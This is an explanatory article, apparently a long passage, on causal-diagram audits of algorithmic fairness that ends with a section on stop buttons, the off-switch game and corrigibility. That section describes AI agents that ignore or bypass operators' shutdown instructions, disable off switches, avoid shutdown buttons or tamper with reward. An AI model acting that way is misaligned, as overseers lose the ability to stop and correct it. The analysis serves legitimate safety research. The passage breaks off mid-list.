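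A grade predictor could be unfair with respect to gender by predicting 1 for one gender and 0 for the other. But it would gain nothing by doing so, and its accuracy in the invented model would be only 0.5.

For race, the invented model does have a response incentive, and every counterfactually fair predictor in it has an accuracy of exactly 0.5. Changing an applicant's race always changes their high school, so among applicants of the same gender, a fair predictor must predict 1 with the same probability for both schools. It therefore loses at one school any accuracy it gains at the other. A predictor with accuracy above 0.5 must be unfair, which is a stronger conclusion than the earlier one that it responds to race.

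According to Carey and colleagues, the main advantage of this approach is that an auditor can assess a whole training set-up, or a class of them, instead of checking each trained model for unfairness.

### Why withholding the attribute is not enough

Fairness through unawareness is a common precaution that removes protected attributes from a system's inputs. The grade predictor meets this standard because race is not one of its inputs, but its predictions still respond to race through the student's high school.

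An auditor who compares applicants of different races with the same inputs could easily miss that the prediction depends on race. Two applicants of the same gender from the same high school always receive the same prediction, so the comparison shows no difference. Counterfactual fairness instead compares an applicant's prediction with the one the same person would have received if they were of a different race and had therefore attended a different school.

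Editing one entry in a person's record can be misleading for the same reason. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives an example in which someone has a 60% probability of receiving a loan, and the question is whether it would have been the same if the person had been a woman. Changing only the gender entry does not answer this question, because gender influences other entries in the record.

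Withholding an attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict drivers' accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. As an invented numerical version, let race and aggression each be independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A driver's liking for red cars is the sum of the two, and the number of accidents equals aggression. The insurer observes the liking for red cars, and its loss is the square of its prediction error.

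| Race | Aggression | Liking for red cars | Best prediction without race | Best prediction with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the insurer doesn't observe race, its best prediction is half the driver's liking for red cars. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 therefore raises the prediction by 0.5. If the insurer also observes race, it can subtract race from the liking for red cars and recover the driver's aggression exactly. Changing race then changes race and the liking for red cars by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same. Observing race makes the predictions fair and reduces the expected loss from 0.125 to 0.

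The fair prediction still uses a variable that race affects. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) explains that counterfactual fairness allows this as long as the prediction uses the variable to infer noise terms or potential outcomes. Here the prediction uses the liking for red cars only to infer aggression, which race does not affect.

Comparing drivers with the same liking for red cars would give the wrong answer for both predictors. When the liking is 1, the fair predictor outputs 1 for drivers of race 0 and 0 for drivers of race 1, while the unfair predictor outputs 0.5 for both races.

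Giving race to the grade predictor would not make it fair, because race affects grades themselves through schooling. In the insurance example, race affects the observed preference but not accidents, so the predictor can remove race's influence without losing accuracy. Kusner and colleagues describe a case like the university's, in which race affects where people live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more recorded arrests there. A linear model trained to predict arrests from race and neighbourhood is still counterfactually unfair.

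They also examined unawareness using survey records of 21,790 US law students. One model predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, and another also used race and sex. The model without race and sex was slightly less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.894 compared with 0.873. Its predictions still shifted when the researchers changed students' race in a fitted causal model, though less than the other model's. Changing sex had little effect on the predictions because sex had little influence on the scores. These findings depend on the assumed causal model, in which race, sex and an unobserved "knowledge" variable determine the exam scores and both sets of grades.

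### Value of information as a warning of proxies

If the university stops giving the predictor the applicant's high school, the predictor can no longer respond to race. But observing race would then raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.74, as calculated earlier, so race has value of information. Everitt and colleagues suggest that checking for value of information can reveal this kind of risk before the system gains access to the attribute through a correlated input.

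For example, suppose the developers add a postcode that takes two values, depends only on race, and matches it with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. A grade prediction based on the postcode is correct with probability 0.74q + 0.26(1 − q), so the postcode increases accuracy by 0.48(q − 0.5). If q is 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.692. Any postcode that matches race better than chance has value here, because the predictor has no other useful information. An optimal predictor will therefore use it, and race will again have a response incentive.

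A proxy can also be a cause of the protected attribute. If the predictor observes the race of an applicant's mother, it may use it as evidence of the applicant's race. An intervention on the applicant's race does not change the mother's, so the predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues argue that the list of protected attributes is mistaken in such cases, because if race is protected, its causes, such as the mother's race, should normally be protected too. An auditor who followed this advice would test the mother's race and find the incentive. Testing race for value of information before the developers added either input would have warned of both proxies.

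A finding that race has no value of information is less useful. Carey and colleagues proposed a combined criterion, under which a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the protected attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. The criterion relies on the argument that a classifier with no incentive to infer an attribute has no incentive to treat people differently because of it. By this criterion, neither the accident program nor the original grade predictor has an incentive to be unfair with respect to race. But race has no value to the grade predictor only because high school already provides all the information about grades that race would. The combined criterion may suit somebody who considers high school a legitimate basis for prediction, but it does not test for counterfactual fairness. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues described value of information as less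 closely related to counterfactual fairness than response incentives are.

### Whether an intervention on race makes sense

Some critics doubt that it is meaningful to ask how a person would have fared with a different race. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) refers to the view that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of separate elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. On this view, it is unclear which elements an intervention on race should change, and so what any counterfactual about race means. The critical works it cites include *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021).

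Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. Kusner and colleagues also consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* dismisses as a "zombie" the argument that no aspect of race can be a cause because no single intervention obviously controls them all.

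These replies show that particular aspects of race can have effects, but not which aspects an audit should consider. An auditor can make that choice explicit by replacing the race node with several nodes, such as perceived race and family neighbourhood. If only neighbourhood affects which high school people attend, the grade predictor may have an incentive to respond to neighbourhood but not to perceived race. The university must then decide on moral or legal grounds whether that dependence counts as racial unfairness, since this cannot be determined from the diagram.

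### Whether data can show what would have happened

Even if an intervention on race is well defined, data may not show how it would have affected a particular person, because infinitely many sets of functions can fit the same observations and experiments. Kusner and colleagues accept this and recommend treating the chosen functions as provisional conjectures.

In the invented university model, noise flips the school variable for 20% of applicants. In a different model, 60% of applicants attend the school that matches their race, and the rest attend a fixed school whatever their race, 20% school 0 and 20% school 1. Both models give the same results in every possible experiment. But changing race would change the school of every applicant in the original model, and of only 60% in the new one.

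The predictor is unfair in both models, and in any other model that gives the same experimental results. If everyone's race were changed from 0 to 1, the share attending school 1 would rise from 20% to 80%, so at least 60% of applicants would change school. The data do not show exactly whom the unfairness affects.

In other cases, the conclusion depends entirely on an assumption that nobody can test. Suppose that race and high school matched for exactly half of the applicants. In one model, race has no effect on schooling. In another, a coin toss decides whether each applicant attends the school that matches their race or the other one, so changing any applicant's race would change their school. Race has a response incentive only in the second model, but no experiment could distinguish the two.

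Comparing average outcomes would reveal no problem in either model. Kusner and colleagues object to relying on such averages because averages can hide strong discrimination against half of the people and in favour of the other half. However, an auditor who alleges such discrimination needs some reason to prefer the model with the hidden effects.

This objection is weaker against a negative result from the graphical test. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from the attribute to the decision, a counterfactually fair optimal policy exists whatever the functions are, so the auditor has to justify only the arrows in the diagram. To claim that a system does have an incentive to be unfair, the auditor needs either specific functions or a bound like the 60% above.

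The data can also mislead because of how the people in them were selected. A university has grades only for the students it admitted. If it admitted applicants of one race only when they were exceptionally able, race and ability would be related among its students even if they were unrelated among applicants. An auditor who estimated the functions from these records could mistake the effect of admissions for an effect of race. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* reports that difficulties with model fitting affect various causal fairness methods.

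### The audit step by step

1. Draw the diagram with every protected attribute and its causes, and treat causes such as a parent's race as protected too. If it is unclear what changing an attribute would mean, divide it into more specific variables.
2. Look for a directed path from each protected attribute to the decision. If there is none, no policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to that attribute.
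3. Remove the nonrequisite information links and look again. If no path remains, at least one optimal policy is fair, but the trained system may still be unfair.
4. If a path remains, use rough numbers to calculate whether there is a response incentive and how much accuracy a fair policy would lose. Repeat the calculation with other functions that fit the data, and consider protected attributes together as well as separately.
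5. Test each protected attribute for value of information. If it has any, check the inputs for proxies, and repeat the audit whenever the developers add or remove an input.
6. Test the trained system by changing the attribute together with everything it affects, and compare the probabilities of each decision.

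## Changing a system that has an incentive to be unfair

When a protected attribute has a response incentive, every optimal policy is unfair, so training the predictor to be more accurate only brings it closer to an unfair policy. To make the system fair, the designers have to change the inputs, the policies the system may adopt, or the outcome that training rewards.

### Removing an input

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the grade predictor's access to high school. This deletes the arrow from high school to predicted grade, which breaks the only directed path from race to the decision. No policy can then respond to race, even if it is poorly trained. In the invented model, accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

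Removing high school from the predictor's inputs fails if another input depends on race, because the predictor then predicts better by using any proxy for race. Removing only one of two duplicate inputs also achieves nothing. Designers have to cut every directed path from race to the prediction.

Removing an input can also leave a higher loss than necessary. In the earlier insurance example, dropping the drivers' liking for red cars makes the predictions fair but leaves an expected loss of 0.25, whereas adding race as an input makes them fair with no loss.

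### Restricting the policy

Designers can instead keep the inputs and allow only counterfactually fair policies. The diagram stays the same, and an unfair policy would still earn more reward, so the designers have to enforce the restriction throughout training.

The simplest method that Kusner and colleagues propose is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) calls such variables "virtually non-existent" in practice. The grade predictor's only such variable is gender, which is useless for predicting grades.

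Another method is to infer the noise terms and predict from those. If a recorded variable X equals αA + e, where A is the protected attribute and e is noise, and α is known, the predictor can subtract αA from X and use e. The insurer recovers aggression this way. In the university model, the corresponding noise term determines whether an applicant attends the school that matches their race. A predictor that observes race can recover this term, but half of the applicants get good grades whatever its value, so predictions based on it still have an accuracy of 0.5.

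*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that averages a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding attribute value. Every applicant to the university would then get 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. The paper also extends counterfactual fairness from single predictions to sets of likely outcomes.

No method can do better in the university model, as the previous section showed. In other models, a fair predictor may keep much of its accuracy, but the methods that use noise terms or counterfactual predictions need the correct functions. If the functions are wrong, a predictor may satisfy the restriction in the designers' model but not in the real system.

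### Changing the label

The label is the recorded outcome that training rewards the system for predicting. Suppose again that the people who mark the university's exams favour one gender. If they no longer know whose work they are reading, the arrow from gender to grade disappears and the link from gender to the prediction becomes nonrequisite. This change requires a new set of grades to use as labels. An optimal policy might still use gender to break ties, so the designers should also remove that input.

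Blind marking would not remove the incentive to respond to race, because race affects what students have learned. The university could instead train the predictor on each student's grade minus the average for their high school. Under squared error, the best prediction in the invented model is then 0 for everyone, so race has no response incentive. The graphical test could not show this, because the path from high school to the new label is still open. But the predictor would estimate who will do better than their schoolmates, which may not be what the university wants to know. It would also need another input, such as an aptitude test, to make useful estimates.

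### Changing the loss

A predictor can also widen a gap that already exists in its labels, or create one. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness. They measure the gap in a variable V between two groups, a₀ and a₁, by its average total variation:

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀)

For a label Y and a prediction Ŷ, the introduced total variation is

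ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

In the university model, 74% of students of race 1 get a good grade, compared with 26% of students of race 0, so the gap in the labels is 0.48. The optimal yes/no predictor copies high school, so it predicts a good grade for 80% of students of race 1 and 20% of students of race 0, a gap of 0.60. The predictor introduces a variation of 0.12 because it turns a 90% chance of a good grade into a yes and a 10% chance into a no.

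If the university asks for a probability and trains with squared error, the best predictions are 0.9 and 0.1. Their averages are 0.74 and 0.26, so the gap returns to 0.48 and the introduced variation is 0.

The effect can be much larger. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, 80% of male job applicants have a degree in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and the proportions are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The actual pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012, but the optimal yes/no predictor predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, so the predicted pass rates differ by 0.6.

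Ashurst and colleagues prove a graphical criterion for this incentive. A diagram is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has introduced variation exactly when some requisite observation is d-connected to the protected attribute without conditioning on any variables. High school is such an observation.

For losses that make the expected label an optimal prediction, such as squared error, the incentive also requires that the protected attribute is not an input and is d-connected to the utility given the inputs. These are the conditions for the attribute to have value of information. Race has no value of information in the original university diagram, so squared error is enough to close the extra gap.

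The proof uses the fact that the best prediction under such a loss is the average label among people with the same inputs. If also knowing their race would not change that average, the average prediction for each race equals the average label for that race. The same holds if race is already an input, so adding the protected attribute as an input always removes the incentive under these losses.

Their music example shows the effect of adding it when the labels have no gap. Men and women have equal musical aptitude and do equally well in a final test, which 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of the rest pass. The predictor sees only an earlier test. All men with high aptitude, 90% of women with high aptitude and 5% of everyone else pass that one. The table gives the best predictions under squared error, calculated from these figures.

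| Candidate | Earlier test | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman | failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Man | passed | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman | passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |

When the predictor doesn't use gender, its average prediction is 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women. Adding gender as an input makes both averages 0.5, because the predictor can then account for the women whom the earlier test wrongly failed. Women who passed that test get slightly lower predictions than before, and Ashurst and colleagues accept that these women may consider this unfair.

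Applying a cut-off to the predictions afterwards can undo the repair. If the university accepts everyone whose predicted probability is above 0.5, the gap between the races returns to 0.60. It could avoid this by accepting each applicant at random, with a chance equal to their predicted probability, but the accuracy of its yes/no decisions would fall from 0.9 to 0.82.

Changing the loss does not remove the response incentive either. Under squared error, changing an applicant's race still moves their prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.1. The new loss only stops the predictor from adding to the gap in the labels, so it helps little if that gap is itself the problem.

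Ashurst and colleagues also sampled 1,000 random models that met each set of graphical conditions. The introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of them under yes/no scoring and in 16% under losses like squared error. However, random models may not resemble real systems.

### Deciding which paths are objectionable

Some people would object to any influence of race on the predictions. Others would accept an influence that passes through the quality of an applicant's schooling. The standard example of this disagreement is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Men had a higher acceptance rate overall, but, as *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* recounts, the association disappears within departments, because women applied to more competitive ones. A simple diagram has three arrows:

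- gender → department → admission
- gender → admission

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) credits Nabi and Shpitser with defining discrimination as an effect along particular paths. Chiappa developed this definition into path-specific counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision about a person to stay the same when their protected attribute changes only along the unfair paths.

To check the direct path from gender to admission for a woman who applied to Berkeley, one changes her gender in the admission function but keeps the department she chose. In the linear model of *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), this means replacing the gender term in the admission equation. If the path through department is also unfair, one must first correct the department variable in the same way.

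The diagram does not show whether that path is unfair. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) considers the possibility that women avoid some departments because society discourages them. An admissions office might then have reason to object to both paths, even if it treats men and women who apply to the same department identically.

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), Chiappa tested a correction for the direct path on records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, after adding direct discrimination against women to the data. The corrected predictions had an accuracy of 67.1%, close to the desired 67.9%. This shows that the method can remove a known bias with little loss of accuracy, but in a real audit, auditors don't know the bias in advance.

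The response incentive test cannot distinguish gender's direct path to the decision from its path through department. The test changes gender along with everything gender affects, and any directed path in the minimal reduction is enough for a positive result. Suppose a program observes gender and department and learns to imitate biased admissions decisions. Removing gender from its inputs cuts the direct path, but the diagram still admits a response incentive on gender through department. An auditor who accepts gender's influence through department would need a different test.

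Everitt and colleagues left a path-specific criterion to future work, and Ashurst and colleagues later supplied one for introduced effects, which compare the attribute's effect on the predictions with its effect on the labels along a chosen set of paths. A diagram allows an incentive to increase the introduced effect exactly when the chosen set includes a directed path that enters the prediction through a requisite observation. An auditor can therefore check only the paths that somebody objects to.

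Approving a path in advance is risky, because training can change the effect it carries. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers score job applicants. They give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. A program trained with squared error, using only the degree as input, gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4.

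Degree had no effect on the reviewers' scores, but the program uses it as a proxy for gender. The effect of gender through degree rises from 0 to 0.72 points, but the overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so comparing the two groups would suggest an improvement. Methods that suppress only the direct effect of gender may similarly shift it onto a path that the designers have approved.

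Forbidding a direct effect can also make the total effect worse. The insurer that observes race subtracts it from the preference for red cars, so the direct effect of race on the predictions cancels its effect through the cars. Forbidding the direct effect would prevent this subtraction and make the predictions unfair again.

### The case against causal constraints

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that constraints like these can harm the people they are meant to protect. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy that admits no more people than the budget allows and that every decision-maker in a given group would prefer. Their main example is a group of decision-makers who all want more graduates and differ only in how much they value admitting students from an underrepresented race.

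The simulation had 100,000 college applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group, and a college that could admit half. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected both academic preparation and test scores. Preparation affected the chance of graduating. The college saw only each applicant's race and test score. Its utility for each admitted student was the student's probability of graduating, plus 0.25 if the student was from the underrepresented group.

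Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that admitted everyone with probability 0.5. Forbidding only the path from race through opportunities and test scores gave the same lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues also tested three other causal definitions of fairness. For each one, some unconstrained policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

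For example, suppose the university in the model has 1,000 applicants, 500 of each race, and can admit 500. Only 100 applicants of race 0 come from high school 1, compared with 400 of race 1. The university observes race and wants both good grades and more students of race 0. One unconstrained policy admits all 100 applicants of race 0 from school 1, 160 of race 0 from school 0, and 240 of race 1 from school 1. The table gives the expected results.

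| Policy | Admitted, race 0 | Admitted, race 1 | Good grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactually fair policy that fills all places | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Different standards for each race | 260 | 240 | 322 |

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that something similar happens for almost every distribution of applicants, under mild conditions. An efficient policy ranks the applicants within each group and admits those above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. This leaves only one number to adjust, and most of the causal definitions impose more conditions than adjusting one number can satisfy, except by coincidence.

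The lottery follows from a separate theorem. Suppose an applicant with any given score might have received any other score had they been of a different race. Then a fair policy has to give everyone the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could fairly select by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result has an exception when changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount. The college can then set cut-offs that differ by that amount and still be counterfactually fair. The insurance example has this form, which is why its fair predictor can be accurate. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

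Their alternative is to put the desired outcomes, including diversity, directly into the utility, with no fairness constraint. In a causal influence diagram, this adds an arrow from race to utility. Race is then worth observing in its own right, and a response incentive on race may be what the designers want.

The argument assumes that people judge an admissions policy only by its results. Someone who thinks race should never affect a decision could consistently prefer the lottery, and would object to the different standards in the table. The theorem shows how much following that principle may reduce diversity and the number of graduates, but it cannot show that the reduction is too large.

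In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, separates predictions from decisions. A college could rank applicants by fair predictions and then apply other rules, such as a minimum intake from some group. This weakens the objection when fair predictions are still informative, but they are not informative in the university model.

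Silva also warns that a fair prediction may be too optimistic about a person who will go on facing the same disadvantages, such as a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A loan could then leave that person in debt. He suggests that institutions share the burden of failure, for example through public funds for such loans or easier transfers between degree programmes.

### Whether a simpler constraint would do

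Demographic parity requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group. It needs no causal model, so anyone with records of the protected attribute can check it. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that it is "basically equivalent" to counterfactual fairness. If they are right, most of the causal analysis is unnecessary.

They are right about one direction in simple cases, where counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Suppose that nothing in the diagram affects race, as in the university model. If everyone of race 0 had been of race 1, their predictions would have had the same distribution as the actual predictions for race 1. Under a counterfactually fair predictor, changing their race would also have left the distribution of their predictions unchanged. The actual predictions for the two races therefore have the same distribution, so the predictor satisfies demographic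 parity.

The implication can fail if race has causes in the diagram. The predictor that uses the race of an applicant's mother is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own race, but its predictions can still differ greatly between races.

The opposite direction fails even in the university model. Suppose the predictor observes race and must predict a good grade for half of each group. For race 0, it can choose everyone from school 1 and 37.5% of those from school 0. For race 1, it can choose 62.5% of those from school 1 and nobody from school 0. This satisfies demographic parity with an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for any counterfactually fair predictor. But an applicant of race 0 from school 1 is certain to get a good prediction, and would have been certain to get a bad one if they had been of race 1.

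Rosenblatt and Witter prove this direction by starting with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define a hidden variable equal to its prediction, and a new predictor that outputs the hidden variable. Since the hidden variable does not depend on race in their model, the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair. Silva objects that renaming a number does not make it a cause of anything in the world.

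Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the result fails for a causal model fixed in advance, and they consider only cases where they can build a model of their choice. Silva's objection is decisive for an audit because an auditor doesn't have that choice. The auditor's diagram has to describe how the data arose, whatever predictor someone later proposes.

His own counterexample concerns test scores that follow a bell curve in each of two groups. A program subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which guarantees demographic parity. The program is counterfactually fair only if the correlation between the score a person has in one group and the score they would have had in the other is 1, so that everyone keeps their relative position. Nobody can estimate this correlation from data, because no one belongs to both groups.

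Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on several data sets. Two simple methods for demographic parity, one of which rescales predictions in much the same way, did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than three methods from the counterfactual fairness literature. But for one of those three, Rosenblatt and Witter used every input except the protected attributes. Silva points out that this is fairness through unawareness, which the original method was designed to replace.

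Demographic parity can still be used as a quick check. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley example if gender and admission have no hidden common causes. A clear difference in admission rates between genders is then evidence against counterfactual fairness. The check cannot replace a path-specific analysis, because it does not show whether the difference comes from direct discrimination or from the choice of department.

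*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) brings the two definitions closer by redefining counterfactuals. It draws new values for noise, such as a distracting neighbour who affects a pupil's homework, instead of keeping the person's original values. Under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same value of a quantity computed from their record and protected attribute. Developers can adjust an existing predictor to meet this condition, with finite-sample statistical guarantees. But the definition of a response incentive keeps the noise fixed, so a predictor that is fair in this sense may still respond to the attribute.

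## Checking whether an agent responds to instructions

A response incentive on a protected attribute is a warning sign, but designers usually want one on instructions from a human overseer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which an AI system should have an incentive to respond to. The graphical test is the same as before. If it shows that such an incentive is possible, the analyst still has to check whether the agent would follow the instructions.

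### A stop-button model

Suppose a machine is about to take an action that is harmful with probability 0.2. Continuing pays 1 if the action is harmless and −3 if it is harmful, and stopping pays 0. An operator tells the machine to continue or to stop, and this instruction is right 90% of the time, whether or not the action is harmful. The diagram has four arrows:

- harm → instruction → decision
- harm → reward ← decision

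The table gives the probability of each case and the amount that continuing in it adds to the expected reward.

| Instruction | Action harmless | Action harmful | Contribution of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66 |
| Stop | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.08 − 0.54 = −0.46 |

A machine that ignores the instruction does best by always continuing, which earns 0.66 − 0.46 = 0.2. Following the instruction earns 0.66 and is the only optimal policy. The instruction therefore has a value of information of 0.46 and a response incentive. Harm also has a response incentive because changing whether the action is harmful changes the instruction, even though the machine cannot see harm itself.

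The incentive depends on the operator's accuracy, q. After an instruction to stop, continuing contributes 0.8(1 − q) − 0.6q, which is negative only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the operator is right half the time, the best policy is to continue regardless of the instruction.

### Two changes that remove the incentive

Suppose the designers give the machine a reward of 1 for continuing, whether or not the action is harmful. This deletes the arrow from harm to reward. The only remaining path from the instruction to the reward runs through the decision, so that path is closed and the instruction is nonrequisite. The machine always continues and receives the maximum reward, but the people affected still get an average of only 0.2.

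In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a chatbot with this kind of objective. Its developers train it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a no-go result for a wide class of sequential tasks with a similar mismatch. In these tasks, the agent receives no reward after shutdown but still receives a positive reward in states that people consider catastrophic. It can also tamper with its reward by replacing it with a larger constant.

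The incentive also disappears if the reward stays the same but the machine can observe whether the action is harmful. This adds the arrow harm → decision, which closes the path instruction ← harm → reward at harm and makes the instruction nonrequisite again. The machine now continues exactly when the action is harmless. It earns 0.8, more than it could by following an operator who makes mistakes. In 8% of cases, it continues after the operator has told it to stop.

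If the diagram is correct, people benefit from this disobedience. But if the machine observes only the output of a faulty harm detector, it may continue with a harmful action, and an operator who notices the fault cannot correct the machine because it ignores instructions.

### The off-switch game

An agent may also be able to prevent an instruction from having any effect. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what the human values. The robot has three options:

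- carry out an action immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth Uₐ to the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either permit it or switch the robot off

Let π(Uₐ) be the probability that the human permits an action worth Uₐ. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and that of its best alternative:

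Δ = E[π(Uₐ) Uₐ] − max(E[Uₐ], 0)

With the payoffs of the stop-button model, Δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if the human never makes a mistake. If the human is right 90% of the time, Δ = 0.66 − 0.2 = 0.46, the same as the value of the instruction. This is because the robot can learn something about the value of the action from the human's choice. It would learn nothing from being switched off by lightning, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to that.

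Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, meaning that the human permits an action exactly when it is worth at least 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But a robot that is sure the action is worth 1 expects only 0.9 from waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time, so it bypasses the human.

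For a human who makes mistakes, they also derive a formula that assumes the robot's beliefs about Uₐ follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(Uₐ)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track the action's value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it equally often but at random. In their example, the second term should be larger when a car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to switch it off.

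Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines appropriately uncertain about their objectives. Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and in their simulations this effect was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that the human's choice is the only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself, like the machine that can see harm directly.

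### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the correct probabilities. Suppose the machine in the stop-button model believes that the action is harmful with probability p. After an instruction to stop, it calculates that continuing contributes 0.1(1 − p) − 2.7p, which is positive if p is below 1/28, or about 3.6%. A machine that puts the risk at 3% when it is 20% will therefore continue whatever the operator says, and will earn 0.2 instead of 0.66. The diagram is the same whether the machine's estimate is right or wrong, so the graphical test cannot reveal the problem.

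*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game. A CIRL system tries to maximise a human's utility while learning about it from the human's behaviour. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

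A faulty system takes the risky action regardless of what the human says or what it learns about the preference. The human loses 50 units of utility in 5% of cases, which reduces the expected utility by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected utility is negative whatever the human does. Adding a stop button doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it would do better by ignoring the button. Carey notes that an incorrect prior could cause the same problem.

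Programmers could instead hard-code the system to stop when a human presses a button. The human can then order the safe action and press the button if the system takes the risky one, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. This works only if the system can't avoid the situation in which the button takes effect, because a faulty system will avoid it if it can.

People need a stop button most when something else in the system has gone wrong. Carey therefore argues that the button should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being correct. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

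### Responding without obeying

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may respond to an instruction without obeying it. Suppose the operator in the stop-button model has misread the controls and gives the wrong instruction 90% of the time. The only optimal policy is then to do the opposite of what the operator says, which earns 0.66.

An agent may also respond to instructions only in some circumstances. Suppose the operator and the machine's own harm sensor are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently of each other. The table shows how much continuing contributes in each case.

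| Instruction | Sensor | Contribution of continuing | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | harmless | 0.642 | continue |
| Continue | harmful | 0.018 | continue |
| Stop | harmless | 0.018 | continue |
| Stop | harmful | −0.478 | stop |

The best policy is to stop only if the operator and the sensor both indicate harm. It earns 0.678, slightly more than the 0.66 from always following the instruction. The instruction has a response incentive because, when the sensor indicates harm, it determines whether the machine stops. But if somebody intervened to make every instruction "stop", the machine would stop only 26% of the time.

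Conversely, a machine that always stops obeys every instruction to stop without responding to any of them. Apart from this case, an objective can guarantee obedience only if it creates a response incentive, because without one some optimal policy ignores the instruction. As these examples show, a response incentive does not by itself guarantee obedience.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define what else is needed. In their shutdown problem, an AI system makes an early decision D₁, which may influence a human's request H. The system then makes a second decision, D₂, which influences whether it shuts down, S. This affects the human's utility, U. A value of 0 for H means that the human requests shutdown, and a value of 0 for S means that the system and any other agents it has created have shut down. They define three conditions:

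- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if somebody sets the request to shutdown, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect a better result from shutdown than from the system's actual policy.
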